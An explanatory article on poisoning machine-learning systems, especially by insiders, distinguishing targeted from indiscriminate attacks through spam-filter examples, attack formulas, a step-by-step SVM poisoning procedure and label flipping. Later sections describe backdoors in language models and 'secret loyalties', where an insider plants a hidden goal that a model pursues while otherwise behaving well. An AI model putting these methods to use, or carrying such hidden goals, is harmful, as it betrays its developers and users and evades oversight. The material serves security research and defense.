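# Targeted and indiscriminate poisoning of machine-learning systems by insiders, and the access each requires

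## How a model is trained and where it can be tampered with

In machine learning, a computer fits a program, called a model, to examples instead of a programmer writing out the rules. Spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and chatbots are all built this way. The examples largely determine what the model will do, so a person who can change them, or change the process that fits the model to them, can change the model's behaviour. An attack that interferes with training is called a causative attack. The best-known form is poisoning, which means adding or changing training data. Outsiders can sometimes poison a model, for instance by publishing web pages that a developer later collects. An insider, meaning someone whose role gives them authorised access to part of the training pipeline, can often tamper with training much more directly.

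### From an email to a spam filter

A spam filter shows the whole process on a small scale. Suppose a furniture company trains its own, and a customer emails an order for forty chairs. The mail server keeps a copy of the order with the company's past messages. This copy is raw data, meaning the original object before anyone has turned it into numbers. Data engineers usually handle this collection stage. Their tasks include finding data sources, checking that the organisation may lawfully use them, and gathering and cleaning the data, according to *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024), a survey of 150 academic and 48 other sources on how organisations run machine learning in production.

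Somebody then attaches a label, which is the answer the model should give. The label is "legitimate" for the chair order and "spam" for an advertisement from a fake pharmacy. In many projects, data engineers, data scientists and domain experts (such as neurologists on a medical project) still share the work of labelling by hand. Users of a spam filter often label their own mail by moving messages into or out of the junk folder. The messages and labels that the filter will learn from make up the training set.

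The next step is preprocessing, in which data engineers delete duplicates, discard unreadable records, fill in missing values and put everything into one format. They might strip the formatting codes and logo from the chair order. Engineers do most of this work with scripts, so whoever maintains the scripts can alter thousands of records without opening any of them.

A learning algorithm needs numbers, so another piece of code converts each cleaned message into a list of numbers called its feature vector. The function that does this is the feature map, written φ. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes the features of SpamBayes, an open-source filter that has one feature for each token (roughly, each word), recording whether the message contains it. With a toy vocabulary of "chairs", "deliver", "invoice", "lottery" and "winner", an order that contains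 only the first two words becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Data scientists and data engineers usually design the features, with advice from product or security specialists. Many organisations save the finished vectors in a database called a feature store, and training reads them from there. Nobody needs to open the original email again, and changing the stored vector would not alter that email.

A data scientist chooses the learning algorithm, trains the filter, and tests it on a held-out test set of labelled messages not used in training. If the filter gets enough of them right, or does better than the version in use, engineers build it into the mail system, often after a manager approves. They then monitor it, and a drop in performance or the arrival of new data can lead to retraining. The data used to retrain it may include mail that the filter has already sorted.

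Tampering can get past the held-out test, which is the main check on a finished model. Test messages drawn from the same corrupted store as the training messages may carry the same false labels. Even a clean test set may reveal little. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that large neural networks can memorise poisoned samples without doing much worse on ordinary ones.

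Job titles don't reliably show which parts of the pipeline a person can access. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), an interview study in the semiconductor industry, reports heavy overlap between roles. One participant described data scientists who run the entire pipeline, from data extraction to model development, because most teams lack dedicated data engineers. In a team like that, a single person handles the raw messages, the features and the model. Interviews in one industry don't establish how common this is elsewhere.

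### What training computes

Write the training set as pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where xᵢ is a message and yᵢ its label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights or parameters, written together as w. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's output lies from the label. One common choice is the squared error: if the filter gives the chair order a spam score of 0.9 when the label is 0, the loss is 0.81, while a score of 0.1 would bring it down to 0.01. Training, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) set it out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, is a search for the function with the smallest total loss over the training set. With the feature map shown explicitly:

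ŵ = the w that minimises Σᵢ ℓ( f(φ(xᵢ), w), yᵢ )

Each record adds one term to the sum and can therefore change the weights. SpamBayes instead computes its scores from how often each token appears in spam and in legitimate mail, so its training messages also determine the result.

The fitted filter divides the space of feature vectors into a region it treats as spam and a region it treats as legitimate. The border between them is the decision boundary, and most poisoning works by moving it. Fitting a model to past data makes sense only if future data will look similar. Barreno and colleagues call this assumption stationarity, and a poisoner deliberately violates it.

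A programmer can write the feature map of a spam filter by hand. Image systems usually rely on a trained neural network for the same job, and a developer who lacks the data to train one may download it and fit only a small classifier on top. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, describe this arrangement as fine-tuning: the classifier f changes and φ stays as it was. The network is then a fixed, or frozen, feature extractor. Freezing makes an attacker's calculations easier, because a given picture has the same feature vector before and after training. (Developers also use "fine-tuning" for further training that adjusts the whole network, in which case the vectors move.)

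### Attacks during training and attacks after it

Barreno and colleagues distinguished causative attacks, which alter the training process, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and work on the model by other means, such as probing it with inputs or analysing it offline. Either kind of attack can be aimed at one input or at a whole class of them.

In a causative attack that Huang and colleagues tried on the SpamBayes filter, the attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The filter trains on them as spam and gives those words higher spam scores. Legitimate email that uses many of the same words, such as an order for chairs, may then land in the junk folder. In an exploratory attack, a spammer tries to get an advertisement past a filter already in use by disguising its telltale words or padding it with innocent text.

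Huang and colleagues also describe attack and defense as a game with a fixed order of moves. The defender first picks a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know which algorithm the defender chose, then picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data the model will meet later. The algorithm learns from the training data, and its predictions are tested on the later data. In an exploratory attack, the game is the same except that the attacker doesn't alter the training data.

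These early papers dealt with influence over training data, and later taxonomies cover more of the pipeline. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists four things an attacker might control during training: part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters, and the code of the learning algorithm. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, mention attackers who insert code into the loss function, so that training favours the attacker's goal even when the data is clean. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, regard every phase of a typical pipeline as vulnerable, including retraining.

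An outsider cannot reach much of this, and early research mostly assumed an outsider. Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could create only malicious messages, and left insiders, who might alter legitimate ones, to future work. Fourteen years later, Esfandiari and colleagues still wrote that standard security procedures for machine learning do not cover insider attacks.

An insider's options depend on their permissions. Read access lets them see a part of the pipeline, such as the stored features, and write access lets them change it. An insider cannot poison a system with read access alone, but NIST notes that seeing the data, code or parameters may be crucial to an attacker who cannot modify them, because stronger attacks require that knowledge.

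### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A poisoner chooses data, and the learner then fits a model to it. To choose well, the poisoner has to anticipate the fit. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Simplified from the version in Cinà and colleagues, it reads:

choose P to maximise L(V, ŵ(P)),

where ŵ(P) = the w that minimises the total loss over D ∪ P

D is the clean training data, and P is the set of poisoned records, which the attacker chooses from the possible changes. V is the set of inputs, either a broad sample or a chosen few, on which the attacker wants the model to make mistakes, and L measures the model's loss on V. The upper line is the attacker's problem, and the lower line is the learner's. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) emphasises that the poison affects the upper line only through the weights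 that training produces.

Barreno and colleagues analyse an anomaly detector that treats as normal anything within a fixed distance R of the mean of its training points. The mean minimises the total squared distance to those points, so the learner's problem can be solved exactly. Adding one point p to N points with mean m moves the mean to m + (p − m)/(N + 1). The attacker wants to move the normal region until it covers some forbidden point G. Since the detector retrains only on points that it already accepts as normal, the best strategy is to place new points at the edge of the region, on the line towards G, and to repeat this after each retraining. Even though the attacker in this model supplies every new point, the number of poisoned points needed, starting from N clean points, is a multiple of N that grows exponentially with the distance the centre must travel, measured in units of R.

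For a neural network, no formula gives the exact effect of a candidate poison, so an attacker would have to train the network on each candidate to find out. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes methods that replace full training with several training steps, and classes other poisoning techniques as heuristics for the same two-level problem. Esfandiari and colleagues object that this view leaves out attacks that optimise nothing, such as pasting a small coloured square onto some pictures and changing their labels. They are right that these attackers don't optimise, but the two-level problem still describes well what the attackers hope will happen when somebody trains on the pictures.

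Poisoning describes only some of what insiders can do. A person who can rewrite the loss function, or overwrite the weights after training, can change the model without tampering with its data.

### The same stages in a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through several rounds of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the whole sequence on a small scale, with models of up to 4 billion parameters. The first round, pre-training, used 100 billion tokens of web text. The later rounds, called post-training, turned the models into assistants that carry out tasks by typing commands.

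| Round of training | Data | What does the work of a label | Who can typically change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Text, much of it from the public web | The next token of the text itself | Anyone who publishes on the web; staff who assemble the text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions with example answers | The example answer | Staff, contractors, contributors to outside datasets |
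| Preference training | Pairs of answers to one prompt | The choice of the better answer | Annotators and staff |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Tasks that a program can mark | The program's verdict | Staff who write the tasks and the marking code |

Outsiders have the most opportunity to tamper with a model during pre-training. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add documents making up at most 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens in their experiment, but who has no access to the model, the training code or any later stage. A page published on the web may not reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces planted content through web crawling, text extraction and quality filtering, and the filters may remove it. An insider with write access to the filtered text can add content without going through these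 steps.

Sources differ on how exposed the later rounds of training are to tampering. Hu and colleagues treat post-training data as usually private and safe, which would mean only insiders could tamper with it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes organisations that typically depend on crowdsourcing or open-source contributions for their instruction data and have difficulty vetting it. Both can be true, since a developer's exposure depends on where it gets its examples.

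The counterpart of the feature vector is the internal representation, the list of numbers that each layer of the network computes from a piece of text. Pre-training produces these features without an engineer designing them, and later rounds of training usually keep changing them unless the developer freezes the layers concerned. The network recomputes them each time it reads a text, so ordinary language-model training has no feature store for an insider to edit.

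## What makes an attack targeted or indiscriminate

In the two-level problem, V stands for the inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. A rival of the furniture company might care about a single email, the order for forty chairs, which makes the attack targeted. A vandal might want the company's spam filter to fail on as much mail as possible, which makes the attack indiscriminate. The attacks differ in this way even if both attackers have the same access and send the same kind of poisoned message.

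### The specificity axis

Barreno and colleagues named this property specificity in their 2006 paper and called it "a continuous spectrum". At the targeted end, the attacker aims at one point or a small set of points. At the indiscriminate end, the attacker has a looser goal that covers a very general class of points, such as "any false negative" (a harmful input that a detector passes as harmless). An attack on all mail from one supplier would fall between the two ends.

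The example of "any false negative" is a little misleading, because a spammer who wants any false negative is satisfied once a single advertisement gets through, whereas a vandal needs the filter to fail often. Neither cares which messages the filter gets wrong. Later definitions of indiscriminate attacks usually describe the vandal. Cinà and colleagues, for example, define an indiscriminate poisoner as one who tries to maximise the model's error on clean test samples.

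Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, combine specificity with two other axes and treat all three as independent. One is influence, which separates causative from exploratory attacks. The other is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful input past the system as a false negative, while an availability attack denies service to legitimate users, usually through false positives. Causative attacks therefore come in four kinds, shown here for a spam filter:

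| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | The filter learns to pass one particular advertisement | The filter learns to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid |
| **Indiscriminate** | The filter learns to pass at least one of many variants of an advertisement | The filter learns to block legitimate mail in general |

A spammer can help one particular advertisement get past a filter by first sending a harmless message made of the same words. In the 2010 paper's example, the advertisement is "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the harmless message is "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur gives both messages the same feature vector. If it trains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it will tend to pass the advertisement too.

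Barreno and colleagues describe how researchers had already tried attacks of both security types on network defenses. Newsome and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a program that learns to recognise computer viruses, by putting a meaningless feature into every malicious sample in its training data. Polygraph then treated the feature as a necessary part of the virus, so a virus without it got through. Chung and Mok attacked Autograph, which writes rules for blocking worms. Their machine first scanned the network so that Autograph would class it as infected, then sent traffic that resembled ordinary requests for one resource. Autograph learned rules that blocked legitimate users from that resource.

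### Why targeted does not mean integrity

Chung and Mok's attack was targeted but let nothing harmful through, and the same is true of an attack that blocks a competitor's bid. Conversely, a spammer with hundreds of variants of an advertisement can mount an indiscriminate attack on integrity without blocking any legitimate mail.

Even so, many authors merge the two distinctions. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses "indiscriminate" and "availability" interchangeably, and pairs "targeted" with "integrity". This probably comes from a change in what the security terms mean. In the 2010 taxonomy, integrity and availability differ by the type of error. Cinà and colleagues instead define an integrity violation as malicious activity that evades detection "without compromising normal system operation", and an availability violation as one that does compromise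 it. This makes the extent of the damage part of the definition. A model that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds has no harmful class, so false positives and false negatives lose their security meaning, which leaves mainly the extent of the damage to distinguish the two violations. An attack on a single photograph leaves the system working, so it counts as an integrity violation.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, distinguish whom an attack affects from the kind of harm it does. They class a poisoning attack that denies service as targeted if it affects a specific user or service, and as indiscriminate if it affects any of them. Confusing the two distinctions can mislead an investigator. If a poisoned spam filter has sent a legitimate bid to the junk folder, someone told to expect a targeted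 integrity attack will look for harmful mail in the inbox instead.

### The two aims as objectives

Let x\* be the chosen input and y\* its correct label. A targeted attacker's problem is to

choose P to maximise ℓ( f(φ(x\*), ŵ(P)), y\* )

An indiscriminate attacker's problem is to

choose P to maximise E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼T [ ℓ( f(φ(x), ŵ(P)), y ) ]

T is the test distribution, the inputs that the model will ordinarily receive, and E is the average over it. The training step that produces ŵ(P) is the same in both problems. Replacing T with a distribution q that gives most weight to the inputs the attacker cares about most turns the two formulas into one. The attack is fully targeted if q puts all its weight on x\* and fully indiscriminate if q equals T. This matches the account in the 2010 paper, where a targeted attack concentrates the defender's loss on a few inputs and an indiscriminate attack spreads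 it over many. The spammer who needs only one success aims to maximise the largest loss over the variants instead of the average.

The targeted formula does not limit how the attack affects other inputs, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice has to add a requirement that the model keep working on them. In the version by Muñoz-González and colleagues, the attacker gives each example in a validation set the label the model should produce, keeping the true label wherever the model should behave normally. A successful attack can then have almost no visible effect on the overall error rate. If it makes a filter misclassify one more message out of 10,000, the error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points.

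The same method can be used for attacks that range from targeted to indiscriminate. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes a way to compute alterations to training images, designed mainly to make a model misclassify one target image. The method was adapted to several targets by averaging the loss over them, and to indiscriminate attacks by averaging it over random batches of held-out images. The more targeted variants reached double-digit success rates, while the more indiscriminate ones raised the model's error by a few percentage points. *MetaPoison* attributes this difference to the many more constraints on the poison when the objective covers all the held-out images.

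### Two attacks on one spam filter

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried an indiscriminate and a targeted attack on the SpamBayes filter (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker could write the body of an email but had little control over its header, and the filter always trained on the attacker's messages as spam.

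SpamBayes first gives each word w a raw spam score:

N_H · N_S(w) / ( N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w) )

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those containing w. Suppose "deliver" occurs in 100 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages, giving it a raw score of 0.09. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.52. The filter then moves the scores of rare words towards a default value and combines the scores of the words that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail into one score for the message. By default, it labels a message legitimate if this score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

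Nelson and colleagues treat both attacks as the problem of choosing the attack email a that maximises E_{m∼p}[ I_a(m) ], where m is the next legitimate message, I_a(m) is its spam score after the filter has trained on a, and p describes what the attacker knows about m. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack email doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. The attacker therefore gains by including every word that m might contain. An attacker who knows nothing about m would include every possible word, which can be approximated by sending a dictionary, while one who knows m exactly needs only the words in it.

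In this formula, a broad p represents the attacker's ignorance, while q in the general objective represents what the attacker wants. The two can differ because a rival may want to block one bid without knowing how its author will word it.

The researchers built one version of the dictionary attack from an English dictionary of 98,568 words and another from the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion forums. They also simulated an ideal attack that included every token. The training set held 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. When 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. It did more damage than the English dictionary version because it included slang and common misspellings. The share of messages understates the attack's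 size because the emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original dataset.

The researchers tested the focused attack on 20 legitimate emails, using a training set of 5,000 messages. They simulated an attacker who correctly guesses each word of the target email with a fixed probability. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 emails as 16% of the original inbox, but they come to 6%.) With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

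The same group proposed a defense called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains a small filter with and without each candidate message, compares the two versions on a quiz set of labelled mail, and discards the candidate if it lowers accuracy too much. In the 2008 test, RONI caught every dictionary email and flagged no ordinary spam. On a quiz set of 50 messages, each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. RONI did not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam.

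Barreno and colleagues ran a larger test in the 2010 paper, using training sets of about 1,000 messages, with attack emails making up 1%. In the table, the dictionary rows cover all legitimate test mail, while the focused rows cover only the targets.

| Attack | Classified as legitimate, without RONI | Classified as legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal attack with every token | 4.6% | 95% |
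| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, 100% guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI again rejected every dictionary email. It rejected 7% of the focused emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The quiz detects dictionary emails because they make the filter less accurate on almost any message. A focused email makes it less accurate on one future message, and the quiz may contain nothing similar. A defender could add similar messages to the quiz, but would have to guess which messages an attacker might want to block.

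RONI also had drawbacks. Without any attack, it threw out about 3% of ordinary training messages, and the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised fell from 97% to 95%. Training took about a hundred times as long. Still, some such check on legitimate mail is necessary, because the dictionary attacks raised the share of spam caught from 80% to at least 98%, and a manager who looked only at that number would have seen an improvement.

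Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each training run, reasoning that a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike. The filter then stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, but even when attack emails made up 1% of the training data, it labelled almost all spam as "unsure".

All the attackers in these experiments were outsiders. According to the 2010 paper, an attacker who could also get messages into training as legitimate mail would probably find integrity attacks easier but gain little for availability attacks. An insider who can change labels has this ability, and its value depends on the kind of error the insider wants to cause.

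### The other meaning of "targeted"

Some researchers, particularly in computer vision, call an attack targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. Muñoz-González and colleagues call such an attack error-specific, and call an attack error-generic when the attacker accepts any wrong answer. The distinction matters only when a model has at least three possible answers, because with two, each input has only one wrong answer.

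Suppose the furniture company also trains a model that sorts mail into orders, invoices and complaints. An attack meant to get one supplier's invoice put in any folder except invoices would be targeted and error-generic. If the attacker wanted that invoice put in complaints, the attack would be targeted and error-specific. An attack on everyone's mail would be indiscriminate. It would be error-generic if it scattered the mail at random, and error-specific if it sent all of it to complaints.

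The objective changes accordingly. An error-generic attacker maximises the loss on V with its true labels. An error-specific attacker makes a copy of V, called V′, fills in the wanted labels, and solves

choose P to minimise L(V′, ŵ(P))

The minimum appears because the attacker now wants the model to agree with the labels.

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, uses "targeted" only to describe which inputs an attack affects, and warns that also using it to describe which error the attack causes creates confusion. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) recommends the same separation. But *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) includes both in its definition, under which a targeted attack makes the model assign a particular test example to a particular wrong class. When a paper reports a success rate for targeted attacks, a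 reader therefore has to check whether any wrong answer counted as a success, because causing a chosen wrong answer is at least as hard as causing any wrong answer.

### NIST's current categories

The latest edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, published in March 2025, distinguishes four kinds of poisoning for systems that classify or predict. Availability poisoning degrades the model in general. Targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a small number of samples. Backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify inputs that contain a trigger, and model poisoning alters the trained model directly. The first three are defined by their effects, but model poisoning is a method, and someone who overwrites a model's weights may be after any of those three effects.

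NIST classes both targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations, which it defines broadly as forcing a system to make predictions that suit the attacker. The older taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues classes the focused attack on SpamBayes as a targeted availability attack, because it blocks legitimate mail. Under NIST's definitions, the same attack is targeted poisoning, and therefore an integrity violation, because it affects few messages. The number of inputs an attack affects is a better guide than its category name when comparing the two taxonomies.

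NIST's summary of the SpamBayes work also wrongly describes the attackers as knowing the training data, the features and the model. In the 2008 paper, the dictionary attacker may know only the language in which the victim's mail is likely to be written. An insider mounting that attack would need a way to get messages into training, but no read access to the training set.

The 2025 edition covers generative AI, such as chatbots, in a separate section. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, this section includes a class called misuse, in which an attacker tries to get around a model's restrictions and obtain harmful output. Misuse can include data poisoning. Someone who poisons a chatbot so that it will help with a forbidden task may not want to degrade it, so "availability" describes this kind of attack poorly.

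### Cases that strain the definitions

A backdoor can affect any input that contains its trigger. In NIST's account, the first backdoor attack on image classifiers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, after which the classifier gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. The attack is very broad if measured by the number of possible pictures it can affect, but it hardly changes the average loss over the test distribution because almost no ordinary picture has the patch. Cinà and colleagues avoid having to call backdoors either targeted or indiscriminate by making them a third category. Backdoors should be classified by their definition, since the trigger distinguishes them from other poisoning attacks.

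It also matters who controls the trigger. NIST describes backdoor attacks as requiring control of both the training data and the test input, yet it also reports attacks on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. People wear these for reasons unrelated to an attack. If the trigger is common enough, the attack causes errors in ordinary use without further action by the attacker, and the overall error rate rises.

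A subpopulation attack aims at a whole group of inputs, such as every order from a hotel. According to NIST, attackers can define the group by certain features or by finding clusters in the model's internal representations. The number of poisoned samples needed grows in proportion to the size of the group. NIST discusses the attack under targeted poisoning, which fits Nelson and colleagues' view that a targeted attack may be directed at one particular type of email. However, under the usual definition, a targeted attack aims at a small, chosen set of inputs, and a subpopulation can be large.

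Whether an attack on a group of inputs is targeted depends on its specificity, which is a matter of degree and is best expressed as a number. If the group makes up a share s of ordinary inputs and the attack raises the error rate within it by d, the overall error rate rises by s × d, as long as other inputs are unaffected. An attack that makes the model wrong on half of the hotel orders adds half a percentage point to the overall error rate if hotels send 1% of the mail, and 20 points if they send 40%. The 1% case is close to the targeted end of the spectrum, while the 40% case would look much like an indiscriminate attack to anyone monitoring accuracy.

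Narrow training data might also cause broad misbehaviour. For example, someone might add answers on one subject to a chatbot's fine-tuning data, and the chatbot might then give harmful answers on many others. Whether such an attack is targeted or indiscriminate depends on what the attacker meant to achieve, not on the subject of the poisoned records. If the attacker expected and wanted the effect to spread, the attack is indiscriminate. If the attacker wanted to change answers only on the original subject, it is a targeted attack with side effects. An investigator who doesn't know the motive can still measure how widely the harmful answers extend across subjects, and should describe that separately from the breadth of the data.

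A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency in a model to serve a particular person or group. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes two forms, and includes an employee of an AI company among the people who might plant one. In one form, a password in the input activates the loyalty, which makes it a backdoor, although the behaviour it triggers is far more complicated than a wrong label. An insider could later place the password in a company's code base or in the model's standing instructions.

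In the other form, the model pursues the hidden goal all the time and needs no password. Any input might give it an opportunity, so the attacker cannot list the affected inputs beforehand. In that respect the attack resembles an indiscriminate one. But the model might behave well on nearly every input and act only when it could help its hidden principal, which would leave the average loss almost unchanged. Specificity, as a property of inputs, therefore describes this attack poorly. Error specificity fits better, because the attacker chooses the result, such as advancing one person's interests, and lets the model determine when to act.

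Forethought presents the piece as a rough research note. It thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. In January 2026, the piece's author judged that behavioural tests could probably still catch a secret loyalty. Testing average accuracy would be a poor way to look for one.

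## How indiscriminate poisoning works

To make the furniture company's spam filter fail on mail in general, a vandal needs enough poison to outweigh the correct records in the training set. Each record pulls the weights towards values that fit it, and training settles where the pulls balance. If a few poisoned messages move the weights to a point where the filter misclassifies much of the clean mail, the high loss on that mail pulls them strongly back.

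A record affects training through its gradient, which gives, for each weight, how quickly the record's loss would rise if the weight increased. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Suppose that, at the weights the attacker wants, 1,000 clean records have an average gradient of 0.2 for one weight. Thirty poisoned records, equal to 3% of the clean data, would need an average gradient of about −6.7 to cancel the clean records' total, which is about 33 times the size of the clean average. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) accordingly predicts that indiscriminate poison will have large gradients that point against those of the clean data.

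Indiscriminate poisoning is harder on some datasets than on others. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the strongest attacks then available on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. With 3% poison, error rose by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, by about 9 points on photographs of dogs and fish, and by over 30 on the Enron spam data. The attacks did about equally well on any one dataset. For bell-shaped distributions, Suya and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can resist even the best possible attack if the classes are far apart and vary little, and the attacker can place poison only within a small region. These properties also largely explained the differences between the real datasets.

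### Flipping labels

An insider who can edit stored labels can poison the filter without any mathematics. They change some messages' labels from "legitimate" to "spam" or the reverse, leave the text alone, and wait for the next retraining. Each flip replaces a record that moved the weights in the right direction with one that moves them in the wrong direction, which gives the insider an advantage over someone who can only add records.

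Random flips are still inefficient. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, about nine in ten labels in any group of similar messages remain right, and a model that follows the majority will still answer correctly. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) measured the effect on three classifiers, each trained on 8,000 images of digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The last three columns give the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at each share of wrong training labels.

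| Classifier and images | Accuracy with correct labels | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Linear support vector machine, digits | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Random forest, digits | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression, clothing | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Linear support vector machine, clothing | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
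| Random forest, clothing | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, which probably explains why scattered errors hardly affected it. Each figure comes from a single run tested on 2,000 images, so differences of less than a point mean little.

An attacker can do more harm by choosing which labels to flip than by flipping them at random. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Xiao and Eckert treated this choice as an optimisation problem and searched for the flips that would maximise a support vector machine's error. Such a search requires knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm, whereas random flipping requires only write access to the labels.

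### Crafting records against a linear classifier

A support vector machine (SVM) places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. The records at the edge of the gap or inside it, called support vectors, determine where the boundary runs, while records well outside the gap on the correct side have no influence. For a record with label y (+1 or −1) and SVM output f(x), the loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which reaches zero once the record is far enough on the correct side.

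In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to craft a single harmful record. Their attacker knows the training data and the algorithm, and has a separate validation set on which to measure the damage. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker copies a record from one class and gives the copy the other class's label.
2. They train the SVM on the clean data plus the copy, and add up its loss on the validation set.
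3. They calculate which change to the copy's features would raise that loss fastest.
4. They make a small change in that direction, update the SVM, and repeat from step 3 until the loss stops rising.

The calculation in step 3 is difficult because moving the copy also moves the boundary. Biggio and colleagues used the fact that a fully trained SVM satisfies a known set of equations. As long as the same records remain support vectors, a tiny change to the copy shifts the solution smoothly, and solving a linear system gives the rate of the shift. The search can stall if the copy ends up well outside the gap on the side that matches its false label, because it then no longer affects the boundary.

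They tried the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they illustrated, one crafted image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%, well above the rate the flipped label had produced before any crafting. The crafting changed the images visibly, for example by straightening the foot of a 7 until it resembled a 1. With only 100 training images, however, the crafted image had little clean data to outweigh. Eleven years later, Suya and colleagues found that on larger sets of digits, three poisoned records per hundred clean ones often had far less effect.

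The latest measurements of this kind, in Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt's *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), cover another linear classifier, logistic regression. The attack fixes the labels of the poisoned records in advance and optimises all their features together. Adding poisoned records equal to 5% of the clean records lowered accuracy by 26.0 points on Spambase (a collection of 4,601 emails), 13.2 points on a test for forged banknotes, and 1.4 points on breast-cancer biopsies. At 20%, the losses were 26.7, 28.7 and 9.9 points. The attack had almost no effect on a dataset of stock-market movements, but the clean model there was right only 51.2% of the time.

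Computing an attack took less than a second on seven of the eight datasets. None of the searches for the best possible attack proved within an hour that they had found it, so stronger attacks may exist. But the losses depend on a generous assumption about access, since the optimiser could set any feature to any value within its range, including fractions where real biopsy scores are whole numbers. Some of these vectors may not match any real object, and an attacker who had to submit real objects would have fewer options.

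### Gradient cancelling

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoid training a neural network on each candidate poison. The attacker first picks bad weights, then looks for data that would make training stop at those weights. In the paper's experiments, the bad weights usually came from an earlier method that directly alters a trained model's weights to raise its loss.

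Training can stop only where the average gradient over all the data is zero. At w̃ the clean data has a large average gradient, because the model fits it badly. The poison has to cancel it:

g_clean(w̃) + ε · g_poison(w̃) = 0

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned records, and ε is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. Since an exact zero may be out of reach, the attacker solves

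choose the poisoned records to minimise ½ ‖ g_clean(w̃) + ε · g_poison(w̃) ‖²

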